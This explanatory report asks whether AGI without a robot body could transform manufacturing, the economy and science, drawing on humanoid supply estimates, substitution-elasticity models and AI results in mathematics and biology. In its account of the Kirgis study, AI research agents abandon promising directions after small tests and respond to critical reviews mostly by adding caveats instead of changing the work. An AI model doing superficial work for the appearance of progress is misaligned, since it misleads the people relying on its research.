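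Tesla's Fremont line went from its last cars to its first robots in under six months, and Denain and Rivière find that a full refit of an American car plant takes six to ten months. They also estimate that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to a car plant's 0.1 vehicles. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so on that estimate the whole car industry could make about 80 million humanoids a year and reach a billion in just over twelve years. But the 0.09 figure comes from one company's target, discounted by 40%, for a factory that now makes at most 500 robots a year. Converting car plants is also a one-time gain, after which further growth requires new factories.

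### Parts, factories and wear

The supply of parts mostly limits how many robots could be built at first. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each component with the number used in a fairly simple humanoid. The tightest constraint is reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint.

| Component | Humanoids per year if robots took the entire current supply |
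|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors, high-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Meeting Tesla's goal of a million robots a year would take twice the world's current output of planetary reducers, if Optimus needs as many as the robot in this calculation. But suppliers can expand, because making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip-making. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

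Hands could tighten this limit. Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and a general move to such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. 易 reports that Tesla still finds the hands the hardest part of the hardware, and that the slowest supplier among those providing some 10,000 parts limits how fast the whole robot can be built. Denain and Rivière reply that simple grippers are enough for warehouses and light manufacturing, the likeliest early customers. But a robot that met a physical definition of AGI would also have to find a key in a pocket, so it may be harder to mass-produce than the robots companies buy first.

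Bearings and batteries are much less of a problem. Factories make tens of billions of bearings and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. If each humanoid carried 2 kilowatt-hours, a year's battery output would be enough for a billion. Tesla says that batteries limit how fast it can expand vehicle production, but a car needs many times more battery capacity than a humanoid. The magnets in robot motors are a political risk because most strong magnets come from China. An export ban could stop an American manufacturer without much reducing the number of robots the world can build. Chips are more likely to limit the growth rate, since chip plants are slow to build and data centres compete for their output.

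Factories and permits also limit the growth rate. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Companies can build many factories at once, but only if they order them before demand is certain. Slow permits would shift production to countries that grant them faster.

Wear limits both how fast the stock of robots can grow and how large it can get. Musk says that Optimus still has to become more reliable and last longer. Suppose that one robot in five wears out each year. Factories that would otherwise double the stock every year would then take about 1.4 years to double it, because some of their output would only replace broken machines. If annual output is constant, the stock stops growing when it reaches that output times the average lifetime. iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*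 (2026) gives the planned capacity of Tesla's Texas plant as 10 million robots a year. With an average lifetime of five years, that plant could never support more than 50 million robots. Maintaining a billion robots with the same lifetime would require 200 million replacements a year.

Energy and raw materials ultimately limit the number of robots, but that limit is probably far above a billion. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body. They also argue that shortages of materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. But those economies grew by a few per cent a year, so people had decades to adjust. A robot industry that doubled every year would have much less time, so a shortage of copper or rare earths could slow its growth even if it did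 not limit the final number of robots.

Denain and Rivière combine the limits on parts and factories in a forecast. They assume that robots become able to do most manual work and demand surges at the end of 2027, with ordinary people still running the factories. By the end of 2030, they estimate, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They leave out the feedback loop Davidson and Hadshar rely on, in which robots build robots, because it would matter only after many capable robots were at work. On this forecast, a system could meet even a demanding physical definition of AGI in 2027, and people would still be doing nearly all the world's physical work three years later.

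## Whether AI without bodies could transform the economy

For some years, an AI that can do any desk job may have to work in an economy where people still do the building, cooking and nursing. Some researchers think it would transform that economy anyway, because remote work is a large share of paid work. The usual objection is that desk work and physical work depend on each other. An AI architect might design a million houses in a day, but the number of finished houses would still depend on bricklayers.

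How much a shortage of bricklayers would slow the economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input, such as mental work, makes up for less of another, such as physical work.

### A model with two kinds of work

Economists often describe production from two inputs with this formula:

Y = [*a*R^ρ + (1 − *a*)P^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work and P the amount of physical work, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The share of income that goes to remote work today is *a*. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = R^*a* × P^(1 − *a*).)

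Suppose *a* is 0.4, which lies between the estimated share of US jobs that people can do from home and the estimated share of all wages that those jobs pay. AI then multiplies the amount of remote work while the amount of physical work stays the same.

| σ | Output, ten times the remote work | Output, a hundred times | Output, unlimited remote work | Physical work's share of income, at ten times |
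|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 94% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | No limit | 60% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 21 | No limit | 32% |

At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to Y = 1/(0.4/R + 0.6/P). With P held at 1, output approaches 1/0.6, or 1.67, as R grows, because the first term approaches zero. Similarly, if a commuter spends 40% of their travel time on a train, even an instantaneous train would make the whole journey only 1.67 times as fast.

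In a restaurant, σ is low because unlimited menus, bookings and bookkeeping would barely increase the number of dinners the same cooks could serve. It would be higher if better planning saved the cooks a lot of time, or if customers were happy to stay at home with a film that an AI had made for them. Substitution can therefore happen in the workplace or in what people choose to buy. If σ is above 1, the economy shifts towards whatever AI makes cheap and output can grow without limit, but if σ is below 1, most of the money goes to the cooks.

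Even the low ceiling, an economy 1.67 times as large, would be a big gain by ordinary standards, though it would happen only once. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 26 years to grow that much.

### Barnett's estimate

Matthew Barnett applies this formula to the United States in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*. He had GPT-4o label every task in O*NET, the occupational database that Dingel and Neiman used, as remote or not. It labeled 34% of tasks as remote, but the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations.

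Barnett then supposes that AI multiplies remote work by 100 to 1,000 and that half the people it displaces move to physical jobs. This could require tens of billions of digital workers. Running 10 billion of them would take the equivalent of about 250 million H100 chips, which he thinks could exist in the early 2030s. US output roughly doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10, which he considers the more likely case.

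Barnett bases part of his case for a high elasticity on the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He argues that it would have fallen much further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. He also fitted the formula to US data since 2008 and got a σ of 12.9, but says to treat this figure with great caution.

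The pandemic is poor evidence on whether extra remote work can make up for a lack of physical work. An accountant working from home does the same accounting in a different place, which doesn't show that more accounting can make up for less bricklaying. Barnett accepts that the data may show only that much office work never had to be done in an office. He replies that a larger remote share would also imply large gains from AI, but those gains would be much smaller than he expects. If 60% of work were remote and σ were 0.5, unlimited remote work would multiply output by 2.5, rather than by 10.

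*Comment on Barnett (2025)* adds that the tasks that moved online were the ones most suited to online work, and that government stimulus supported output at the time, both of which make σ look higher than it is.

Barnett also uses estimates of how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones. A review of 682 such estimates found that most lie between 1 and 3, though correcting for publication bias may put the figure nearer 4. But skilled workers include surgeons and electricians, who do physical work, so these estimates don't directly measure how easily remote work replaces physical work. His pessimistic value of 0.5 comes from models of how people trade off food against other goods. According to the reply, that value was a rough guess, and studies of how industries buy from one another find values much closer to zero.

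The reply's main argument is that σ need not stay constant. Its example is an economy with an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm that both use remote and physical work. Customers switch easily between the two firms' services, but neither firm can replace much of its physical work with remote work. Measured today, the economy's overall elasticity is about 10, as in Barnett's optimistic case. As remote work gets cheaper, customers turn to accounting, until the small amount of physical work that accountants need becomes the bottleneck. In one version, output stalls at about 2.3 times its starting level. In another, where the accountants need less physical work, output still grows about fiftyfold. The example therefore shows that a bottleneck can appear, but not at what level of output.

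Barnett's optimistic case is hard to believe for a thousandfold increase in remote work. His formula gives an economy about 300 times as large, although physical work grows by only about a quarter, and more than 99% of income goes to remote work. People would have to want hundreds of times as much of things that need almost no building, cooking or carrying. A high σ might hold for the first doubling of remote work, but the pandemic data cannot show that it would hold for a thousandfold increase.

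### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back a process its weak links. The usual example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after its rubber O-rings became brittle in the cold and leaked. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

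Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by just 19%. The two-input formula gives the same result if remote work is half of all inputs, its supply is unlimited and σ is 0.2. If σ is 0.5, output doubles. People who agree that physical work would be a bottleneck can therefore disagree about the size of the gain by a factor of about five.

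Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 between tasks in general. They base this partly on studies of how easily machines replace labour, most of which find elasticities below 1. Those elasticities should be higher than the one between tasks, because when machines get cheaper, a firm can also give them more tasks.

They also cite the share of US business income paid for computers and other information technology, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, its share should have risen as it became cheaper.

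This supports a low σ, though AI may spread to many more tasks than computers did. Jones and Tonetti find that automation has raised productivity mostly by taking over new tasks. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they had, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. AI without a body could raise productivity in the same way as it spread through remote work, but it would eventually run out of remote tasks to take over.

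Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth and call their results preliminary. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, income becomes infinite in the model around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. A system that could not do physical work would leave many of those links in place.

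Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, also expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. They disagree partly about when capable robots will arrive.

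### Which physical work growth depends on

Not all physical work has to be a bottleneck. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. For example, an economy might need more electricity to keep growing, but not more haircuts.

In Restrepo's model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. Growth then comes from adding compute. Wages approach the value of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo predicts most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo says only that much of it "may never be automated".

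His model assumes an AGI that can do *all* economically valuable work using compute. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise him for defining AGI in economic terms. This definition is much broader than one limited to cognitive tasks, and a system without a body would need robots to meet it.

Restrepo's distinction still helps with the narrower case. If hairdressing and restaurant cooking are supplementary, people could go on doing them without slowing growth. But growth based on compute requires more chip factories, power stations and data centres, and building them is physical work. That work is a bottleneck, though it may involve a fairly small part of the workforce. If electricians were scarce, higher pay could draw people into the trade from less essential jobs.

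### Fast growth before the ceiling

A low elasticity limits how far output can rise, but output can still grow very fast for a few years before it reaches that limit. If unlimited remote work arrived over five years and raised output 1.67 times, growth would average nearly 11% a year.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models this early period. It assumes that AI does only cognitive work and that robotics does not advance rapidly, and it sets σ at 0.5. It compares three scenarios with a path without AI. The scenarios are illustrations, and the paper assigns them no probabilities.

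| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Output growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in all other occupations compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

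Korinek and colleagues compare the extreme scenario with earlier work on how AGI might accelerate growth, including Korinek and Suh's 2024 scenarios. Growth of 15% a year would be more than three times the fastest rate of the 1990s dot-com boom, so in this model AI could transform the economy without robots, at least for a time. Builders and cleaners would gain because their work would be scarce, while nearly 18% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

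The extreme scenario would be hard to reach with AI that has no body. The occupations it counts as cognitive employ 62% of workers and include nurses, schoolteachers and shop cashiers, who do much of their work physically. In the scenario, AI performs 30% of all tasks, weighted by pay. By Barnett's unweighted count, only 34% of tasks are remote, so AI would have to take over nearly all remote work by 2030. The country would also have 56% more capital than without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that investment would respond faster than past saving suggests, because much of the new capital would be computing equipment that takes a year or two to build. If AI had no body, people would have to do most of that building.

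### People as the hands

The main reply to the weak-links argument is that AI could direct human workers. An untrained person with a camera and an earpiece could repair a boiler while an AI system diagnosed the fault from the video and explained each step. Davidson and Hadshar expect the build-up of robots to begin with AI directing people in this way.

In the model, this raises P. Suppose a quarter of physical workers' time goes on working out what to do, looking things up and waiting for instructions, and AI eliminates all of it. They would get a third more done. Former desk workers could also take physical jobs, with AI to guide them. The table shows the effect of each change when *a* is 0.4 and σ is 0.5, assuming the newcomers are as productive as existing workers.

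| Change in addition to unlimited remote work | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.67 |
| Physical workers get a third more done | 2.2 |
| All remote workers move to physical jobs | 2.8 |
| Both | 3.7 |

AI that directs people could therefore more than double the low ceiling. Even if every former desk worker helped, Barnett's tenfold increase would also require each physical worker to become 3.6 times as productive.

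The most plausible benefit is helping people change jobs. Korinek and colleagues find that only 10% of unemployed managers and professionals who get a new job take one outside the cognitive occupations, compared with 28% of sales and office workers. One obstacle is that they lack the skills for other work. A lawyer, for example, may not know how to wire a house. An AI that could explain the wiring, check each connection through a camera and stop a dangerous mistake might shorten the training considerably.

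Satellite navigation already works somewhat like this. It lets someone who has never seen a city make deliveries in it, which once took years of local knowledge. But the driver can still drive only one van at a time, and the software doesn't teach anyone to drive.

Instructions help little with tacit skill, which people can't fully put into words. A plasterer knows from the drag on the trowel when the wall is ready to smooth. A camera can't measure that drag, and a beginner told to "press a little harder" still has to learn how hard that is. The expert operators in RoboDojo knew what they wanted the robot to do, but they also relied on long practice. AI direction should therefore help more with diagnosing a fault than with plastering, and hardly at all with carrying bricks, where the worker already knows what to do.

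The available figures suggest that AI has barely begun to direct physical work. Korinek and colleagues cite an index of the share of each occupation's task time that involves significant use of Claude. It averages 0.22 in cognitive occupations and 0.01 in others. The data are from late 2025, cover a single assistant, and measure how much workers used it rather than how much it could help them. The paper's productivity estimates, gains of roughly 35% to 57% per task, come from field trials of cognitive tasks, so they can't be used to predict how much a bricklayer would benefit from AI instructions through an earpiece.

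### What the data from 2026 can show

Early evidence from software fits the idea of weak links. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

However, none of those steps requires a body. Reviewing code and deciding what to release are remote tasks, and a more capable AI might do them too. Downloads depend on what people want and have time for. The study is therefore good evidence that making one input abundant doesn't automatically produce more of the final product, but it doesn't show how well remote work substitutes for physical work.

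McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found a similar gap between use and results. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Fewer than four in ten firms reported any effect on operating profit. Profit is an imperfect measure of output, because competition can force firms to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices. Companies may also spend heavily on a technology for years before they reorganise their work around it.

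A small effect and the beginning of a large one would still look alike in such data. In Korinek and colleagues' model, output in the three scenarios differs by no more than a few tenths of a percent until mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

Economists may learn more from pay than from total output once AI does a large part of remote work. The share of income going to physical work should rise if σ is below 1, as in the top two rows of the first table, and fall if σ is above 1. Economists would have to allow for former office workers moving into physical jobs, which would hold down pay there, and for robots starting to do physical work.

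## Whether AI without bodies could transform scientific research

A shortage of physical labor, which could hold back an economy, would affect some sciences much more than others. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a software researcher needs only computers. A biologist can do a good deal on a computer but eventually has to run experiments in a lab, and a doctor testing a drug has to wait for patients to get better or worse.

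### Mathematics

A missing body matters least in mathematics, because a proof needs no experiment. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of the original set in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

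Open problems are harder to judge because nobody has the answers. OpenAI says it tested its models on more open problems after the models had saturated its existing benchmarks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results that the company considered significant. An average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems.

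Independent checking has barely begun. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and has revised 14 others. Those 17 are a small share of the 722 papers, but OpenAI found the problems in its own audit, and outside mathematicians may find more. The group of mathematicians advising OpenAI has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

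Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. This check rules out sign errors in whatever it covers, but it doesn't establish that the formal statement captures the problem mathematicians care about or that the result is interesting. In August OpenAI had released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller set of results on problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten proofs have Lean versions with no unproved steps, so they are much better verified than the October manuscripts that have no Lean version.

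Mathematicians also dispute how much the model did by itself. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who says claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt should be treated as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate them. Earlier, in September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

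Some caution is reasonable given the history. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how an OpenAI manager announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Paul Erdős, when it had only found existing papers that solved them. But ten machine-checked proofs can't have come from a literature search if the problems they solve really were open. AI without a body has very probably produced new mathematics, and how quickly the October release changes the field now depends on how quickly experts can read it. One expert told Information Age that a paper on a favourite problem was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Better AI could fix that too, since writing clearly doesn't require a body.

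### Software and AI research

Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). If so, a project still takes more than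 half as long as it would without AI, even though Claude writes a large majority of the code.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), working outside the AI companies, tested whether AI agents could carry out whole research projects. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. Those researchers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

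The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Each spent less than half its model budget. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and none of these reviews recommended acceptance across dozens of revisions. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went similarly.

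The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, there were only two papers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Even so, the result is compatible with Anthropic's 26%, because Claude could lead many supervised tasks at a company where people choose the direction and still be unable to complete a whole project, from choosing a question to producing a publishable answer.

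A robot would not have helped with any of these failures, because they were errors of judgement, which a cognitively general AI should by definition not make. AI research has slow experiments too, since training a large model can take weeks however quickly somebody wrote the code. More or faster chips can shorten that wait, but they can't shorten an experiment that depends on a mouse ageing.

### Biology at a computer

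Much of modern biology consists of searching databases and designing molecules, which requires no physical work until the results have to be tested. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, for example, Claude designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. It did this for 15 targets with little human involvement, and outside companies then made and tested the proteins.

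Pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that between 22.6% and 35.1% of the designs worked, depending on the model and how it divided the task, compared with 10 to 15% in a typical campaign. This is a real test because a protein either binds or doesn't. But success varied from 0% on some targets to as much as 90% on others, and most of the targets were already well studied. Six of the targets had also been used in design contests, and for four of those Claude had access to the human entries, though Anthropic had told it not to use them.

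Anthropic's best-known biological claim is harder to assess. On 23 September 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, the company announced that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's scientists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* gives the steps:

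1. About 950 copies of Claude searched for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 of these enzymes.
2. They selected about 3,500 candidates, then narrowed those to 20.
3. One copy noticed a long series of regularly repeating DNA next to the gene for one enzyme, in viruses that infect bacteria.
4. Claude counted the repeats, compared the arrangement with known systems and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.
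5. Human scientists took over for the laboratory work.

Biologists already knew of the enzyme, so the claimed discovery is the system around it, including the repeats and a second protein of unknown function, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Experiments showed that cells copy the repeats into short pieces of RNA, as happens in CRISPR. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and outside scientists have not reviewed the results.

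Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same system. He told CNN, in a story Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he had put drafts and analyses into his private Claude account. He said he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought the model might have trained on it, but found it more plausible that people had guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

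If Mestre is right about the match, Claude was not the first to find the system, though it may have found it independently. Different groups often make the same discovery. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Amodei himself mentioned a Stanford team that had described a similar but distinct system. The dispute matters more for how much credit Claude deserves than for how useful AI is to biology. Even on Mestre's account, Claude completed in 21 hours a search that Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or months.

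### Laboratories that a model directs

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes the best-documented closed loop between a model and a laboratory. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed experiments, the laboratory's machines carried them out, and the model used the results to design the next ones. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. The recipe is hard to improve by intuition because it has many interacting ingredients.

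GPT-5 designed each batch for plates with 384 small wells, and a program rejected any design the machines could not carry out. The machines moved the liquids, kept the samples warm and measured how brightly the fluorescent protein glowed. Over six rounds they tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The best one cut the cost of the protein by 40% from the previous record, to $422 per gram according to R&D World. The two companies' paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that this mixture also made 27% more protein per litre.

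GPT-5 needed no dexterity to design the experiments, because it sent its designs as data and ordinary laboratory automation ran them. The results were measured physically, which is better evidence than another model's opinion, though both companies involved have a commercial interest in the result. The experiments covered only one protein in one cell-free system, and people still had to handle reagents and improve the protocols.

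The work also suited machines unusually well, because it consisted of a few operations repeated thousands of times. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that a robot for biology would have to do the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that a good student does almost instinctively. From what he has seen, robots aren't close to this. In Anthropic's own laboratory, people do all the experiments. A model can direct them, as it might direct a builder through an earpiece, but this doesn't increase the number of people available to do the work.

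### How much experiments slow everything else

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei accepts that intelligence is only one of the things research needs. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some data don't exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws restrict experiments on people. He argues that these limits matter most in the short run, because greater intelligence makes it possible to work around them over time, perhaps by replacing a test in live animals with one in a dish. He expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

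One of his examples is CRISPR. Biologists had known about the repeats since the 1980s but took some 25 years to realise that they could use the system to edit genes. Part of the delay was because nobody had the idea, and more intelligence could shorten that part even if experiments took just as long.

The usual objection is that physical experiments limit how fast research can go. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent on physical experiments and 40 on reading, planning, analysis and writing. If AI cuts the 40 days to zero, the project still takes 60 days, which is only 1.67 times as fast.

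But an AI that thinks better might also need fewer experiments. Suppose the 60 days consist of six ten-day rounds of experiments, each depending on the results of the one before.

| Rounds needed | Days of experiment | Speed-up if everything else is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

If each round still took ten days, Amodei's tenfold speed-up would require the AI to finish in one round what used to take six. Halving the number of rounds and making each one three times as fast would also achieve it. Both are conceivable, but they require much more than quick thinking.

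The Ginkgo experiments give some evidence that AI could reduce the number of rounds of experiments needed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 proposed many mixtures that beat the previous record as soon as it had a computer for analysis and a browser to find relevant papers. Reading apparently replaced some trial and error, though results from earlier rounds may also have helped.

Better protein designs are weaker evidence. Raising the success rate from 12.5% to 35.1% reduces the average number of designs a laboratory has to test for each one that works from eight to fewer than three. Because laboratories test designs side by side, this saves money more than time, unless the better designs make a second round unnecessary. If experiment time did fall in the same proportion, the 60 days would become 21 and the whole project would run 4.7 times as fast.

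Rounds could also get shorter, because much of the time isn't spent on the experiment itself. GPT-5 set its record in three rounds over two months, or about three weeks per round, although researchers can measure the results of cell-free reactions on the same day. Preparation, scheduling and repairs presumably took up most of the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* describes a chemical sample that Claude analysed within 25 minutes, while the laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement. A chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour for this analysis, so the sample or the data must have spent most of the four days waiting. AI can eliminate the wait for somebody's attention, but refilling a machine still takes a person or a better robot.

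Generating ideas quickly can also lengthen the backlog of ideas waiting to be tested. Claude's search produced 20 promising candidates in less than a day, and each could occupy a human scientist for months. The gain from AI then depends on whether it can tell which candidate to test first, a kind of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking.

### Field and clinical work

An ecologist who studies how birds breed can observe only one breeding season a year, and some clinical trials have to follow patients for five years. If waiting and physical work take up 90% of a project's time, making the rest instant speeds the project up by only 11%. AI has contributed to drug research before the trial stage. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports Anthropic's claim that a model proposed a protein in *E. coli* as a target for new antimicrobial drugs and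 that laboratory tests have validated the target. Researchers still have to find a drug that acts on the protein and then test it in people.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect the benefit. That number falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, and doctors can recruit them sooner. Choosing a better drug can therefore shorten a trial, just as choosing a better experiment shortens a laboratory project.

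Safety testing is harder to speed up in this way. By the rule of thumb that applied to the robot pouring boiling water, showing that a side effect affects fewer than one in 10,000 patients requires about 30,000 patients with no cases, however well the drug works. Regulators usually approve drugs that have been tested on far fewer people, then watch for rare side effects.

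## How forecasts and claims of arrival change when robotics is left out

In the summer of 2026, published forecasts of AGI ranged from 2028 to 2050 and beyond, and in September two prominent executives said it had already arrived. Some of this spread reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it arises because people mean different things by AGI. Whether it must include robotics is only one of those differences.

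### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting website that combines its users' predictions. For a question about timing, the community median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, according to the combined forecast. Two of the site's questions from 2020 have produced some of the most quoted AGI forecasts, and only one of those questions involves a robot.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires one system to do four things:

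- pass a fairly undemanding Turing test in typed conversation
- work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to in at least 90% of a set of test sentences
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from what appears on the screen

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has a harder list:

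- pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine
- answer exam questions in dozens of subjects
- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions

Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria of the harder question. Judges in its Turing test can send "text, images, and audio files". The candidate must be "a single unified software system", so a company could not pass by pairing a chatbot with someone else's assembly robot.

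The robot may have whatever actuators suit the job, so assembling the model car mostly tests control rather than hardware. The task is also a modest requirement compared with a physical definition of AGI, because a robot that could do it might still be useless in a hospital.

On 26 July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for "general AI". The gap of about four years may not all be due to robotics, because the two questions also use different Turing tests, exams and computer tasks. The tougher Turing test for "general AI" could account for much of the gap.

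A system has to meet all the conditions, so their separate effects on the forecast date can't be added up. Suppose forecasters gave the two-hour Turing test a 60% chance of being passed by 2032 and the model car task a 70% chance. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 42%, and the median date for meeting both would fall after 2032. Dropping either condition would bring the median forward to 2032 or earlier, so neither is solely responsible for the delay.

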